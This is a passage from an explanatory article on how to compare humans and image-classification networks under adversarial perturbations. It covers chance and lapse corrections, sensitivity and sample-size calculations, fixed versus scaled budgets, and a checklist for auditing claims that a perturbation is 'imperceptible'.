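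Attackers probably have to change a picture more to fool a robust network than a standard one, so invalid pictures may be more common in tests of the best networks. The weaker attack used in training may also produce invalid pictures. When Bartoldson and colleagues tried it on a test picture of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog.

### Networks that keep a label for too long

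The starting label can also make a network look better than it is. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large perturbations that leave the network's answer unchanged while people stop recognising the object. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

where x is the original picture and y its correct label. The budget ε is now a minimum, and the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-18 kept the correct label with almost complete confidence even at an L2 norm of 16. In a picture this small, that is about 74 grey levels per pixel value, and the result looks like coloured noise.

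Borji tested five people in a pilot study. They chose among the ten classes or answered "cannot tell". As a control, they also saw pictures with random noise of the same L2 norm. The network was right every time on the attacked pictures in this table:

| L2 norm of the change | People correct, attacked pictures | "Cannot tell", attacked pictures | Judgements of attacked pictures | People correct, random noise |
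|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85% | 7% | 40 | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 16 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 17 | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 19 | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 19 | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 23 | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 12 | 5% |

People could answer "cannot tell", which is reasonable when a picture looks like noise, but the network had to name a class. Scoring both against the starting label ignores this difference and makes people look fragile and the network look perfect. Going by the percentages, people named a class in only 7 of 35 judgements at the two largest sizes and were right in 3 of those 7. That is too few answers to prove anything, but people might have scored above chance if they had been forced to choose.

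The noise control tests whether people fail simply because so much of the picture has changed, but the pilot was too small to settle this. At a norm of 5, people were right on 63% of the attacked pictures and 50% of the noisy ones. Confirming a difference of that size would normally take around 225 judgements for each kind of picture, and the pilot had 19 for the attacked pictures.

Borji relies mainly on other networks in place of people for this question, and their results conflict. CLIP recognised the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures more often than the noisy ones (66% against 17% at a norm of 8). On larger ImageNet photographs the order reversed (33% against 61% at a norm of 100). The pilot therefore supports the claim that people stop recognising these pictures, but not the claim that the pattern of the perturbation matters more to them than its size.

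The attacker also designed each picture to suit one network. A second network, VGG-11, correctly named only 48.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at a norm of 16, and on ImageNet the second network's accuracy fell to zero at the largest sizes. Other networks also fail to recognize the object, so the contrast is not simply between people and machines.

Ordinary robustness scores don't reveal this problem. One adversarially trained network kept 45% accuracy under PGD, yet Borji's attack succeeded against it as reliably as against an undefended one. A full comparison needs to cover both kinds of failure:

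| | Careful viewers still see the original object | Careful viewers no longer see it |
|---|---|---|
| **The network changes its label** | The usual adversarial error | An invalid test picture, and the new label may be reasonable |
| **The network keeps its label** | A correct answer | The opposite error |

### Whole curves and clean pictures

The size of the gap between people and a network also depends on the budget. Suppose that a system's error rate at budget ε is ε³/(ε³ + h³), where h is the budget at which it gets half the pictures wrong. Let h be 10 for a network and 20 for people, so that people always tolerate twice as much change:

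| Budget | Network's errors | People's errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 2% | 10 points |
| 14 | 73% | 26% | 48 points |
| 40 | 98% | 89% | 10 points |

These invented figures describe the same twofold advantage, but a researcher who tested only one budget could report a gap of either 10 or 48 points, depending on the budget. Gaziv and colleagues instead planned for 14 budgets, from 0.1 to 50, and compared the budgets that caused equal error rates to estimate that people tolerate about twice as much change as a robust network.

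Researchers also need to know how accurate people and the network are on clean pictures. Borji used only photographs that the network had already classified correctly, so it started at 100%, while people started at 85% because the pictures are so small. That 15-point difference on clean pictures is part of the 92-point gap at the largest perturbation. To correct for this, researchers can divide each side's accuracy on perturbed pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. Or they can use only pictures that both sides name correctly when clean, but then different people should label the clean and perturbed versions, because anyone who has seen the clean picture already knows the answer.

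### Correcting for chance and lapses

People who see nothing useful still get some answers right by guessing. If a share k of answers comes from recognising the object and the rest are random guesses among m options, the measured accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A score of 75% then means that people recognised the object 50% of the time if they had two options, and 72% if they had nine.

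To detect whether a perturbation influenced people, researchers should compare their answers with those for clean pictures, not with random guessing. In the nine-category experiment, someone who sees nothing and guesses picks "crab" 11% of the time, but someone who clearly sees a dog hardly ever picks it. People misnamed 11.6% of the clean pictures in the noise test, so if their mistakes were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each category would get about 1.5% of the answers. A perturbation that raised the share of "crab" answers to 8% would therefore have influenced people, even though 8% is below the guessing rate.

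People also sometimes lapse, answering without paying attention. Gaziv and colleagues corrected for this, but they estimated each person's lapse rate from only ten pictures of plain shapes, so the individual estimates are rough. A person who lapses on 5% of trials would name all ten shapes correctly about 63% of the time, and the correction would then leave that person's scores unchanged. The average estimate over all 119 people is more reliable.

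Other researchers remove inattentive people instead of correcting their scores. Borji planned to exclude anyone who named fewer than 55% of the clean pictures correctly, though all five participants passed. Either method is reasonable if the researchers set the rule before they see how people did on the perturbed pictures.

### Three calculations from 52% and 85.3%

In the paired comparison by Veerabadran and colleagues, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at a perturbation budget of 2 levels, and a network did so 85.3% of the time. The researchers call inattention a minor factor but don't estimate it. The three calculations below are mine and start from these percentages.

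Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart two things are for an observer compared with the random variation in the observer's impressions. With two options and no preference for either side,

d′ = √2 × z(p)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off a share p of a normal distribution. For people, z(0.52) is 0.050, so d′ is 0.07. For the network, z(0.853) is 1.049, so d′ is 1.48. The network was therefore about 21 times as sensitive, but that ratio is imprecise. If the true figure for people were 51% or 53%, the ratio would be about 42 or 14.

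A standard network always gives the same answer to the same pair, but a person may not. People's d′ therefore reflects their own inconsistency as well as differences between pictures, while the network's d′ reflects only the differences between pictures. Showing people each pair several times would separate these two sources of variation.

The next calculation shows where the earlier figure of 94% for guessing comes from. Suppose that people are as sensitive as the network whenever they pay attention, and let g be the share of trials on which they guess:

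0.52 = 0.5g + 0.853(1 − g)

This gives g = 0.94. Someone who guessed on 94% of trials would pass each attention check 53% of the time. Experiment 4 had eight checks and ended a session after two failures. Only about 5% of such people would have finished, so inattention alone can't explain the gap.

The last calculation gives the number of judgements needed to tell 52% from 50%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is

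n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]²

which comes to about 4,900 independent judgements. If each person makes 24 choices at this budget, that is about 205 people. A study of 20 people would probably miss the effect, and its failure to find one would be no evidence that people are immune.

### Variation across people and pictures

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, because some people are more sensitive or more careful than others. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the average effect at 2 levels was 0.18 times the standard deviation across people. Detecting an effect of that size with the same 80% chance takes about 240 people, more than the 205 calculated above. The researchers didn't use a power calculation to choose their sample size, but their 389 people were enough.

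An average also doesn't show how much people differ. A score of 52% could mean that everyone was slightly influenced, or that about 6% of people were as sensitive as the network and the rest guessed. Only individual scores can distinguish these cases. Results also vary across pictures, and in all three paired experiments people were more sensitive to some target classes than to others.

A result based on few people may not hold for other people, however many pictures they judged. Using few pictures limits a result in the same way, even if many people judge them. Bartoldson and colleagues used 2,629 pictures but only three people, all from their own team, so their judgements provide a lot of evidence about those pictures but little about how much people differ.

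Gaziv and colleagues allowed for both kinds of variation by using the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of people and pictures from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range of uncertainty. Resampling only individual judgements would usually make the range too narrow.

### Fixed and scaled budgets

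Researchers can give every system the same perturbation budget or scale the budget to what each system tolerates. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found that this choice can reverse a ranking of motion-vision models. The study compared convolutional networks with 50 trained versions of a model based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system, all trained on the same task. The inputs were moving stripes, and an attack succeeded if it shifted a model's estimated direction by more than 90 degrees.

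Dhawan computed perturbations on one model and tried them on others, using two kinds of budget:

| Budget | Successful transfer between fly models | Successful transfer between convolutional networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest that fooled the source model | 15% | 29% |
| The same for every model | 61% | 50% |

If the attacker uses the smallest budget that works, the attack stops as soon as the source model fails, so it will not fool a slightly more robust model. A fixed budget for every model is often larger than the attacker needs. For stripes with a contrast of 0.25, a typical fly model failed at a budget of about 0.06, while the fixed budget was 0.08.

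The reversal may be due to chance, because the figures for the convolutional networks come from only 24 outcomes for each kind of budget, with 7 successes under one and 12 under the other. Dhawan therefore treats the rates as descriptive. Still, the example shows how a researcher who tried both budgets and reported only one could choose which group looked more alike.

A fly model can also seem much more fragile with faint stripes, depending on how the researcher reports the perturbation budget. The smallest budget that fooled a typical model was about 13 times as large at a stripe contrast of 0.5 as at 0.05, but as a share of the contrast it stayed between 0.21 and 0.27.

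A fixed budget is right for finding out whether people or networks make more mistakes on the same pictures. To find out whether they make the same kinds of mistake, a researcher may prefer to scale the budgets until both make the same number. Either way, the researcher should write down the scale before seeing the results. Dhawan recorded predictions for many of the other tests in advance and reported the predictions that failed, but none of those listed concerned transfer.

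### Auditing "imperceptible to humans, yet it fools the network"

Researchers who study adversarial perturbations often call a change "imperceptible" when they mean only that it stayed within the customary size limit. For example, the abstract by Bartoldson and colleagues describes the CIFAR-10 problem as one of making classifiers robust to "imperceptible perturbations", but their raters confidently saw the wrong object in some of the attacked pictures, which could not have happened if the changes had been imperceptible.

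Readers can test such a sentence with the questions below. If a question has no answer, part of the sentence is unsupported, though the sentence may still be true.

| What to ask | What a missing answer leaves unsupported |
|---|---|
| Did people try to detect the change, or did the researchers assume that it was too small to see? | "Imperceptible" |
| Did the change survive saving the file, resizing it and viewing it from a normal distance? | Any claim about how the brain handles the perturbation |
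| How long did people look, and did a mask follow? | Any claim about ordinary viewing or about the first pass of visual processing |
| How many people took part, and were they independent of the research team? | "Humans" as a general group |
| Did people and the network have the same question and permitted answers? | Any comparison of their accuracy |
| What counted as the right answer, and did separate viewers confirm that it still fitted the picture? | "Fools" |
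| How did people and the network do on the clean pictures? | The claim that the perturbation caused the errors |
| Was there a control of the same size, such as noise or a flipped perturbation? | The claim that the pattern matters and not just the amount of change |
| Which network was it, and did it have adversarial training? | Any claim about networks in general |
| Whose weights did the attacker use? | The claim that people are more robust, and not just harder to attack |
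| Which budgets did the researchers test, and did they choose the scale in advance? | The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction |
| Does the range of uncertainty cover both people and pictures? | The claim that other people and pictures would give the same result |

If a paper answers none of these questions, its sentence establishes only that one network gave unexpected labels to some altered image files.
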